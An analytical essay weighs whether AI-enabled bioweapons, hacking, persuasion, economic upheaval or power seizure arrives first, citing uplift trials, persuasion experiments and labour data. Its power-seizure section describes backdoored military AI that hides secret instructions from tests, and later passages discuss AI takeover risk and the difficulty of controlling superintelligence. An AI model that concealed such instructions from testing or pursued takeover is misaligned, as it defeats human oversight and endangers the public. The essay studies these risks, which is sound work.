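To cause an epidemic, somebody has to obtain the right material, do delicate laboratory work with it, produce enough, and release it without getting caught or falling ill first. AI can explain a procedure, but a beginner still has to carry it out by hand. Researchers call the ability people gain from AI "uplift", and how much they find depends on whether they test people on paper or in a laboratory.

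Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups of people two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The test shows that AI helped people write better plans, but it can't show whether any of them could have carried one out.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger effect on work that people can do entirely at a computer. Beginners answered biology questions relevant to security, spending up to 13 hours on the hardest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted.

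The best evidence about physical work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted five laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks resembled the work of constructing a virus. One group could use AI, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance easily explains.

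The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Only about nine participants completed the sequence, so the researchers could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The participants were also beginners, and a trained biologist who already has good lab skills might gain more from advice. Finally, the trial used models from mid-2025. AISI's hacking results changed completely between then and December 2026, so a repeat of the trial with current models might also come out differently.

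Still, a fourfold gain on computer tasks and no clear gain in the lab is what you would expect from Alexander's second reason. Beginners using the same models looked like experts on the computer tasks, but nearly all of them were unable to finish the lab work.

### Why AI companies guarded against biology first

The companies introduced their safeguards in the opposite order, first for biological weapons and later for hacking. Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because the model might help people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It did not give a model the same rating for hacking until GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the next level up.

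Anthropic added new protections against hacking when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, because the model had become useful to attackers. It did so even though its policy set no formal threshold for hacking at any level.

Neither company had established that its model could enable a biological attack, so their ratings do not show that biology became dangerous first or that Alexander had the order backwards. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out this ability in Opus 4, and OpenAI likewise described its rating as a precaution. A company that works this way can treat a threshold as crossed because its old tests have become too easy to show that a model is safe.

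The size of the possible harm also matters. Suppose a company thinks a model has a 0.1% chance of enabling an epidemic that would cost the world $10 trillion, and a 90% chance of enabling hacks that would cost $5 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion from the epidemic and $4.5 billion from the hacks. The company should guard against the epidemic first, even though it is almost sure that the hacks will happen and that the epidemic won't. (These numbers are also invented.)

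Safeguards against hacking are also harder to impose. Defending a network takes many of the same skills as attacking it, and Anthropic admits that blocking suspicious requests may interfere with legitimate research. Refusing to help make pathogens inconveniences far fewer customers. A company can also tighten its rules on hacking after the first bad incidents, but an epidemic may be impossible to stop once it has started.

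The order of safeguards therefore mostly reflects which harm the companies most want to avoid. It is also some evidence about timing, since they would hardly have introduced safeguards against biological weapons if they had thought a dangerous model was decades away.

### Whether cyber has come first

The answer depends on which stages you compare.

| Stage | Cyberattack | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
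| AI gives people useful help | By 2025 | By 2025, on paper |
| AI carries out or clearly enables the whole task in a test | April 2026 against a weak network, November 2026 against a strong one | Not in the trial of mid-2025 models |
| Misuse is wide or serious enough that society must respond | Autumn 2026 | No publicly known case |
| Attacks cause a catastrophe | British officials expect attacks on critical infrastructure within two years | No publicly known case |

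Alexander's order has held up when judged by the challenge date. Security agencies in two countries are responding to AI-assisted hacking and asking thousands of organisations to do the same. Judged by the capability date, cyberattack and biological weapons roughly tied at the stage where AI helps a person, as AI 2027 itself implied. Cyberattack leads clearly only at the stage where AI does the whole job.

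Even that lead may come partly from how people test models. AISI can have a model attack a simulated company as often as it likes, for a few hundred dollars per attempt and without endangering anyone. A biology trial needs a laboratory, months of work and dozens of volunteers, and nobody can ethically run one with a real weapon. Researchers will therefore usually discover a new hacking ability soon after a model acquires it, but may discover a biological one much later. The true gap between the capability dates could be smaller than the table shows.

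A mild version of the cyber-first claim holds that AI-assisted hacking would become a widespread problem before AI-assisted bioterrorism. This is now very hard to refute. Investigators would have to show that the attacks of autumn 2026 would have happened without AI, or that an earlier outbreak was an undetected AI-assisted attack.

The stronger claim, that AI will cause a cyber catastrophe before a biological one, is still open. An epidemic would refute it if it killed thousands of people, investigators traced it to someone who could not have caused it without AI, and no AI-run cyberattack had already done comparable harm, such as cutting off power or hospital care across a large region for weeks. Tracing the epidemic could be the hardest part, since scientists still disagree about where covid came from. If they could not agree on the origin of the next epidemic either, nobody would know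 which challenge had come first.

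## The case that persuasion and changes in public reasoning come first

"Persuasion first" can mean that AI will become better than people at changing minds while it is still worse than them at much else. It can also mean that people will routinely use AI to find information and make decisions before AI does anything more dramatic. Either could happen without the other. An AI that could out-argue everyone might have few users. A mediocre persuader could still change how a country thinks if half the population consulted it every day.

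The claim about skill goes back to a social media post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 25 October 2023. Altman expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might have some very strange results. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported it as a warning. It is also a forecast of the order in which these abilities will arrive, though Altman gave neither a date nor a reason.

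In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a reason to think that superhuman persuasion is possible. (The AI 2027 team argued about whether to include it in its scenario, and ended up weakly predicting that it could happen.) Alexander compares Bill Clinton's charisma to Usain Bolt's speed. A few people run much faster than the rest, and Bolt is faster still, which suggests that the best runner is just the luckiest draw from a large population. If nature capped human running at 15 miles an hour, many good athletes would run at almost exactly that speed and nobody would stand out. Charisma seems to be distributed much as running speed is, so it would be a strange coincidence if Clinton had reached the natural limit.

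This makes it likely that persuasive ability can exceed that of the best human, but not that it can do so by much. Persuasion, unlike running, also depends on whether someone else is willing to change their mind. The argument doesn't help with timing, because Alexander has in mind a superintelligence, which would by definition beat people at nearly everything else too. Altman's "well before" therefore needs separate support.

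One possible reason persuasion could come first is the money already spent on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that governments and others spend perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda, and that companies spend hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where they quickly find out what works. A commenter on the forum post *slightly super persuasion will do* guessed instead that superhuman mathematics and programming would arrive long before superhuman persuasion, because it takes so long to learn whether persuasion has worked. The two views differ on how quickly people training an AI can tell whether it has changed someone's mind.

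### Training an AI to change minds

AI models can change people's political opinions in about ten minutes, at least as measured by surveys. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then used 56,283 of these conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

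This added 2.3 points to the effect of a conversation with openly available models. It raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making the model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released the previous summer.

A model's size mattered less than its later training. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Instructing the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people often fear most, added less than one point.

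These results support Altman's order. Someone who wants a persuasive AI can train a modest one for that purpose, so persuasive skill could arrive well before general intelligence. The results also mean that rules at the leading companies probably can't keep the skill scarce for long.

### AI against professionals

In spring 2025, AI was roughly as persuasive as good human-made appeals. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran two experiments with about 10,400 people. In one, Anthropic's Claude argued to some participants that illegal immigrants should be allowed to pay the lower college fees that state residents pay, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The two were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. In the other experiment, a newer Claude model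 did no better than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements, and by one measure did slightly worse.

By the end of the year, AI had become more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations with an AI or a human. To find persuasive humans, they held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. Finally, they hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best performers could win £1,000.

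| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The estimate for AI was higher than for any of the 275 people in the first two experiments. Most of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance.

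The AI beat the world champion debaters mostly by writing more, not with the irresistible face on a video call that Alexander had imagined. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and only tied with the coached debaters.

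Altman's order has therefore held for typed conversations between strangers. The winning models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which nobody would call superhuman in general. The debaters lost in late 2025, several months before any AI completed AISI's simulated attack on a company, so the capability for persuasion arguably arrived before the capability for hacking too. AI has not yet been tested against friends, doctors, politicians or anyone who persuades face to face.

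### Votes, petitions and donations

Before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 people exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people who had favoured the other candidate moved by 2.3 to almost 4 points, but the chats seldom changed how people planned to vote.

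The effects were much larger where opinions were less settled. Voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points towards a candidate they had liked less, and opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs shifted by more than 10 points. If AI persuasion begins to decide elections, it will probably do so first for obscure ballot measures and little-known candidates rather than in a presidential race.

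Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they think shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The setting may explain part of that gap. When Chen and colleagues required survey participants to watch advertisements, the advertisements worked as well as the chatbot.

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk with 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

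The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still increased signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who were unconvinced, while the signatures it gained came mainly from people who already agreed. An AI campaign could therefore produce large protests and many emails without changing opinion polls, and anyone watching only the polls would miss its effects.

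The AI also outperformed the canvassers at fundraising, which was their job. Their firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, so the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to that charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21p.

### How long it lasts

| Effect | Time since the conversation | Share remaining |
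|---|---|---|
| American voters' support for a candidate (Vargiu and Nai) | 1 month | About a third |
| GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Claude's effect on opinions about immigration (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Several models' effect on policy opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Claude's effect on donations (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

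This is a manageable problem for a campaign, which can hold its conversations in the week before the vote. But a lasting change in how a society reasons would require people to keep coming back for more conversations, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off.

### Getting anyone to listen

The best objection to persuasion coming first is that nearly all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid for their attention. The typical conversation in the contest with the debaters took 14 minutes, and outside a study most people would quit. Participants in the voter experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

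Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But chatbot persuasion is harder to scale, because a campaign can buy advertisements on millions of screens, while no one sells long political conversations in bulk. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy, and that this could change as more people used them.

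A hypothetical example shows how much reach matters. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters into a conversation, and the conversation changes the votes of 5% of those voters, or one in a thousand of all votes. A chatbot that half the electorate already uses would change as many votes by swaying one user in 500, an effect too small for any experiment described here to have detected.

The price of attention holds back outsiders far more than the companies that run the chatbots. Those companies could also change people's minds without intending to. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried about the whole world talking to one model, which learns from those conversations and subtly convinces everybody of something without anyone intending it. Cowen answered that, as a professor,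 he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

The experiments partly support Cowen. Of the people who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, so they were not hard to persuade in the short term. Months later, most of the effect had gone. But Altman was describing daily contact for years, and a survey with a single conversation provides little evidence about that.

People might also become more stubborn and suspicious of arguments in general once AI can argue well for anything, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. There is little sign of this so far. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. If people do become more resistant, they would be protected from manipulation, but they would also stop listening to good arguments, including true warnings about the next challenge. That would count against the claim about skill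 but support the claim that AI changes public reasoning early.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

An early version of OpenAI's framework for preparing for dangerous capabilities listed persuasion as one of four potentially catastrophic risks to track, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. In April 2025, eighteen months after Altman's prediction, OpenAI replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dropped persuasion and tracks three areas. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was also missing from the secondary list of risks that need more research, and from similar frameworks at other companies.

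OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its published rules for how models behave, a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In those rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models for manipulation at scale or to erode participation in civic life. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

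OpenAI's decision to stop rating persuasion is only weak evidence that persuasion will come late. The framework is for new risks of severe harm, and it works best when a company can test a model before release and hold it back. A model that can break into a power station is dangerous on its first day. The harm from persuasion would build up over millions of ordinary conversations, each fairly innocent, so a test before release could miss it even if it was only a year away. When OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for hacking, people had a specific date to debate, but persuasion no longer has a rating that could provide one.

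### AI as part of how people think

Forethought calls the path on which public reasoning changes early "epistemics first". On this path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Forethought describes it as infrastructure that supports other activities in the background, rather than a tool used for a particular job or an agent with its own goal. Social platforms build in increasingly powerful systems, so AI has a growing influence on what people see and trust. When AI learns to do larger tasks by itself, those tasks and the knowledge it produces become part of the same infrastructure.

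Forethought expects changes in public reasoning to begin with buggy experiments, followed by products that change many people's habits without changing world affairs much, as social media did. Eventually, it expects something comparable to literacy or liberal democracy. It gives three reasons to expect large changes of some kind before superintelligence: today's systems already seem close to good enough, technology rarely advances in great leaps, and people can adopt a product very quickly once it works well.

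All three would equally support an early economic upheaval. But public reasoning may change first because chatbots already read, write and talk, and a person can ask one for advice without new machinery or an employer's permission. Forethought is more confident that the order matters than that it has the order right.

Another reason MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this challenge as urgent is that AI may be able to disrupt collective reasoning before anyone can use AI to govern the disruption. If so, people can't leave the problem for a wiser AI to solve later, because by then the damage may have affected their judgement about which AI to trust.

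The persuasion experiments support this, although the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to supply facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 contest, how much a persuader got wrong had almost no relation to whether participants thought it had made things up. The researchers could detect errors using an AI fact-checker they had built, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals in the 2025 experiments. AI tools for checking claims thus arrived at about the same time as AI tools for persuasion, but there is no checker that the public uses and trusts during the conversation itself.

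MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a thing is possible, and expect AI to improve public reasoning overall. They point to the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts, which work better than earlier fact-checks partly because they appear quickly and next to the claim. They also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. Costello, who led that experiment, has since found with colleagues that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that customers will prefer honest AI, so competition will reward it. That inference looks weak if customers can't recognise dishonesty. Competition would then reward AI that seems honest, and an independent checker would have to establish whether it is.

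Some beneficial uses already exist. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes a system that informs voters using an ordinary chatbot with carefully written instructions and no special training, so a small civic group could afford something similar. In Japan, a party called Team Mirai grew out of a candidacy built around AI and digital democracy. *Synthetic political actors* records that it won one seat in the upper house in 2025 and 11 in the lower house in 2026, with 3.8 million votes. Most of the other AI-themed candidates that the paper surveys did badly, and one in Britain received 179 votes. Team Mirai's results show that some voters want this kind of politics, but not that anyone reasons better because of it. If the tools do work, they could help with later challenges, and some people want to speed up their development for that reason.

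### Dating a change in how people think

AI could have started to change public reasoning before the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 without anyone being able to prove it. Hospitals notice and report when hackers lock their records, but nobody reports being talked into an opinion by a chatbot, because people usually think the new opinion is their own. They may be right, since people also change their minds for good reasons. If AI spreads through public life as infrastructure, the change may have no clearer arrival date than literacy did.

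Researchers could still look for effects of AI persuasion, most usefully through a trial in a real election. A campaign would offer randomly chosen voters a conversation with an AI, then compare turnout and votes between everyone who got the offer, including the many who ignored it, and voters who were not offered one. If the difference were larger than the usual winning margin in close seats, persuasion would have arrived as a societal challenge by any sensible definition.

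The accidental persuasion Altman describes needs a different test. Companies replace their models on known dates, so if one chatbot's users drifted towards some opinion after an update and its rivals' users did not, the chatbot would be the likely cause. To detect growing stubbornness, researchers could put the same sound arguments to a new sample of people every year and see whether fewer of them changed their minds. Regular surveys could also measure how many people take news and voting advice from AI, and how often they check it against other sources.

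All of these need a comparison with people who do not rely on AI, or with how people reasoned before they relied on it. Such people are still easy to find in 2026, but there will be fewer of them each year.

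## The case that economic upheaval and seizures of power come first

Economic upheaval should be easier to date than a change in how people think, because governments already count jobs, wages and output. People who expect it early point out that AI could cause it without being superintelligent. The boldest version of this view is FAI's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. Its argument has five steps:

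1. AI becomes better than every human expert, though not by a superhuman margin.
2. Companies copy it into billions of artificial workers.
3. Companies put these workers to use, and the economy goes through 5,000 years' worth of change in a couple of months.
4. The change destabilises societies and may cause some states to collapse.
5. Superintelligence arrives when this upheaval is already well under way, so weakened institutions have to deal with it.

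Step 3 depends on fast adoption. Copying a program takes minutes, but a hospital or a bank has to decide to use the copies, give them access to its records and reorganise its staff's work around them. According to FAI, institutions would start to fail even before AI reached human level.

### What artificial workers would do to incomes

FAI relies on the Solow model, a standard account of economic growth in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output. A common version is:

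output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

Suppose companies add nine AI workers for every human one, while the stock of machines and buildings stays the same. Output rises about 4.6-fold. But ten workers now share the equipment that one used to have, so the wage for a given job falls by 54%. Human workers' share of all income falls from two thirds to less than 7%, and the rest goes to whoever owns the AI and the equipment. This could cause serious trouble even though society as a whole would be several times richer.

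This example exaggerates, because it assumes that AI can do every job, including physical ones, and that artificial workers need no equipment of their own. They actually need chips and electricity, and FAI itself predicts that capital will be the limit on growth.

That limit makes "a couple of months" hard to believe. The world economy is thousands of times larger than it was 5,000 years ago, and in this model even a thousandfold increase without extra capital would take more than 30,000 times as much labour. Building the capital takes time too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a humanoid robot could earn back its price in about six months. If its owners spent all the earnings on more robots, a thousandfold increase would take ten doublings, or five years. Outside investors could shorten this, but hardly to two months. Wages halving over five years would still be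 an economic upheaval.

### Whether there is time before superintelligence

Economic upheaval comes first only if employers adopt AI faster than AI companies can turn expert-level AI into superintelligence. If employers need five years and AI companies need one, superintelligence arrives four years before the upheaval. FAI gives no reason to think AI companies would need longer. An AI company would probably be the first to employ a million artificial experts, and it could put them to work on AI research without persuading any customer to change anything.

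Forethought's "turbocharged economy" path avoids this problem by assuming that research speeds up in every field but still needs people. AI systems take on increasingly ambitious tasks and drive growth across many industries. Companies learn by trial and error how to handle roughly human-level AI agents. There are more billionaires and some trillionaires, while many people lose their jobs, and governments may struggle to keep up with industry. The intelligence explosion begins in earnest only after these changes.

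Some evidence suggests that research still needs people. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. But AI can speed up research a great deal without doing it alone, and agents that fail this test one year might pass it the next. The turbocharged economy therefore requires AI to remain, for several years, good enough to replace many office workers but not good enough to replace AI researchers.

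### Slow organisations

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think regulation, professional norms, inertia and political opposition will slow its effects on society. They cite, for example, self-driving cars, which still meet resistance although they are safer than human drivers. They also see existing institutions as a source of stability, whereas FAI expects those institutions to break. An earlier essay by two of the three, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but also normal in the essay's sense.

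If they are right, economic upheaval comes later in the order, after any challenge, such as hacking, that a few people can cause without reorganising a large institution. A handful of people inside an AI company might also seize power early, but a seizure that relied on an army of robots would have to wait for a government to buy the robots.

Slow adoption does not by itself delay superintelligence, however. If AI companies keep advancing while everyone else adapts slowly, the likely result is the silent intelligence explosion that Forethought describes. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that even a superintelligence could not easily overcome these obstacles. Evidence about how fast companies buy software will not settle that disagreement, because the disagreement is about what superintelligence could do once it existed.

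Slow institutions are also easier to overwhelm. Imagine a tribunal that can hear 1,000 appeals a month. People start using AI to write appeals, and it now receives 5,000, all competently argued. The tribunal fails because it didn't adopt AI when the public did, even though no employer has replaced anyone. Software maintainers faced a mild form of this problem in 2026, when the number of recorded flaws more than doubled. This kind of upheaval requires far less than FAI's billions of artificial workers, and the institutional slowness that Kapoor and colleagues describe would make it arrive sooner.

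### The labour figures for 2026

American workers are receiving a smaller share of income, but it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to AI. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers get less than half. If companies ever hired nine artificial workers for every human, this share would collapse, because the statistics count only people's pay.

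The decline in workers' share of income began long before chatbots. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) uses a different measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in early 2026, or about 0.4 points a year. In the second quarter of 2026 it dropped another 0.9 points, to the lowest level since the series began in 1947, while corporate profits rose 9%. The latest drop is much faster than the trend, but one quarter is too short to show that the trend has changed. AI might also reduce workers' share before it replaces anybody, because the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power also count as national income.

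If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should jump, because fewer people would be producing the same amount. Output per hour grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate, output per hour takes 33 years to double. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI.

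Call centres are a better place to look for early effects, since the work consists of talking, reading and typing. Global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

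Yet the outsourcing industry in the Philippines is still growing, though many people expected the country to be among the first to lose jobs. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and continues to expand, although entry-level work is a worry. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, describes rapid growth in call centres across other countries too. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is driving the expansion. These reports are consistent with Revelio's total if companies are moving work to cheaper countries while employing fewer people overall. The Philippine figure also includes many jobs that don't involve answering telephones.

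Economic upheaval has not yet reached society as a whole. The loss of one call-centre job in 19 over almost three years hurts the people affected and matters to countries where such jobs were a route into office work. But American unemployment was still fairly low in September 2026, and governments have not had to respond to mass redundancy as they did to AI-assisted hacking that autumn. Convincing evidence of upheaval would be workers' share of income falling by several percentage points within a year, together with productivity growth far above 2% and rising unemployment among office workers. So far only workers' share is moving in that direction, and it was already falling in 2000.

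### Why people might seize power before AI does

If companies and governments no longer need most people's labour, many people would lose both their jobs and the leverage that comes from being able to strike or resign. It would also become harder to gain wealth without already owning assets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as one way AI could concentrate power. Someone could also use AI to take control of a country, which would concentrate power more suddenly.

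*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the risk of people using AI to seize power comes earlier than the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems end up in control against people's wishes. An AI that helps a president, a general or a chief executive starts with that person's money, staff and legal authority, while an AI acting alone has to acquire these as people try to stop it. Any AI that could take over alone could presumably also do so with a powerful person's help, and some AIs could succeed only with that help. A seizure of power by people therefore requires less capable AI.

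This is a good argument about which events are easier to bring about, but a weaker one about which will happen first. Somebody powerful has to want to seize the country, get access to a good enough model and find that the model will cooperate. AI takeover also requires an AI with goals that conflict with ours. Suppose AI becomes good enough to help a plotter in January and good enough to take over alone in April. A plotter who needs a year to prepare would not be ready before AI could take over, but would have plenty of time if the same improvement took five years. So the order that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose is much more likely to hold in a slow intelligence explosion than in a fast one.

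### What a plotter would need

A dictator today depends on soldiers being willing to fire and officials being willing to carry out orders, and either group can desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could remove this dependence, and they describe several ways a person or group might use AI to gain control. The requirements in the table are partly inferences from their descriptions.

| Route | What AI must be able to do | What must happen first |
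|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces soldiers, police and officials with loyal machines | Do their jobs with little human help | The government builds the machines and hands over the work |
| Insiders at a company plant secret instructions in military AI | Follow the instructions later without revealing them in tests | The armed forces come to depend on the company's AI |
| Hackers take command of an automated army | Break into well-defended military networks | A country has an automated army |
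| A company builds an army of its own | Design weapons and run factories | Robots can build robots quickly |
| A politician uses AI as a strategist | Plan better than the best human teams | The politician gets access to the AI |

Most of these routes depend on physical machines or on cautious institutions trusting AI, so they could take years even if the software were ready tomorrow. AI systems have already broken into real companies' networks during tests, but no fully automated army exists for anyone to steal.

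The AI strategist, by contrast, needs no robots or procurement. It could look for loopholes in election law, search huge amounts of data for blackmail material, and work out how to turn a politician's rivals against one another. Superhuman strategy may arrive late, because political plans are hard to check. But an AI adviser only as good as an experienced political operative could still help someone seize power, particularly if it could do the work of a thousand operatives and never leaked.

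These obstacles complicate the claim that people would seize power before AIs do. A person with AI would find any given route to power easier than an AI alone would. But the person might choose a slow route, such as replacing an army, while an AI took a faster one. The claim is most plausible for someone who already controls a government or an AI company and needs AI to remove only the last few checks on their power.

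Power could also concentrate between countries without a coup. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. If growth keeps accelerating, even a small head start makes that ratio grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies that follow the same curve, e^(t²), one of them a single time step ahead, though they don't forecast that particular curve. The leader is about 20 times larger after one step and about 150 times larger after two. Ordinary growth can also create large gaps if countries grow at different rates. Had the American economy grown half as fast from 1950 to 2020, it would have ended up about the size of Germany's.

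The time to agree on limits to power may run out well before anyone attempts to seize it. Nearly everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, because nobody knows who would be in the group. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain, those people will have a reason to oppose restrictions and more power to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that America and China face a similar choice. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but a country that has already won has no reason to share.

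### Christiano's warning

Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation that September. By his definition of a takeover, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and making the decisions, and anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. Christiano said the chance of this within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

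A week later, in an interview where he spoke as a private citizen (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If AI needs to be superintelligent to take over, these numbers imply that a superintelligence built in such a hurry would have more than a 30% chance of taking over.

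*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have little chance of controlling it. He also thinks that no single current approach gives better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

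Most of this is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison. Christiano did not say that AI takeover was more likely than people to come first in seizing power, and a 10% risk of takeover within one year is compatible with a higher risk that people seize power. But his dates leave almost no time for the slower routes to power. No government could replace its army within a year, and few large employers could reorganise around AI. If Christiano is right about the speed, AI takeover could arrive before economic upheaval, and only people who already controlled the best AI would have time to seize power first.

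AI's results in mathematics are strong evidence of rapid progress but weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to defeat a government, because mathematics is where you would expect AI to be furthest ahead of its other abilities. Christiano's estimate depends on the steps from proving theorems to outmanoeuvring armies, and nobody has a test for those steps comparable to a proof checker. His short dates are the judgement of a well-informed specialist and deserve to be taken seriously, though he acknowledges that few people share his view that AI companies should immediately stop improving their training methods.

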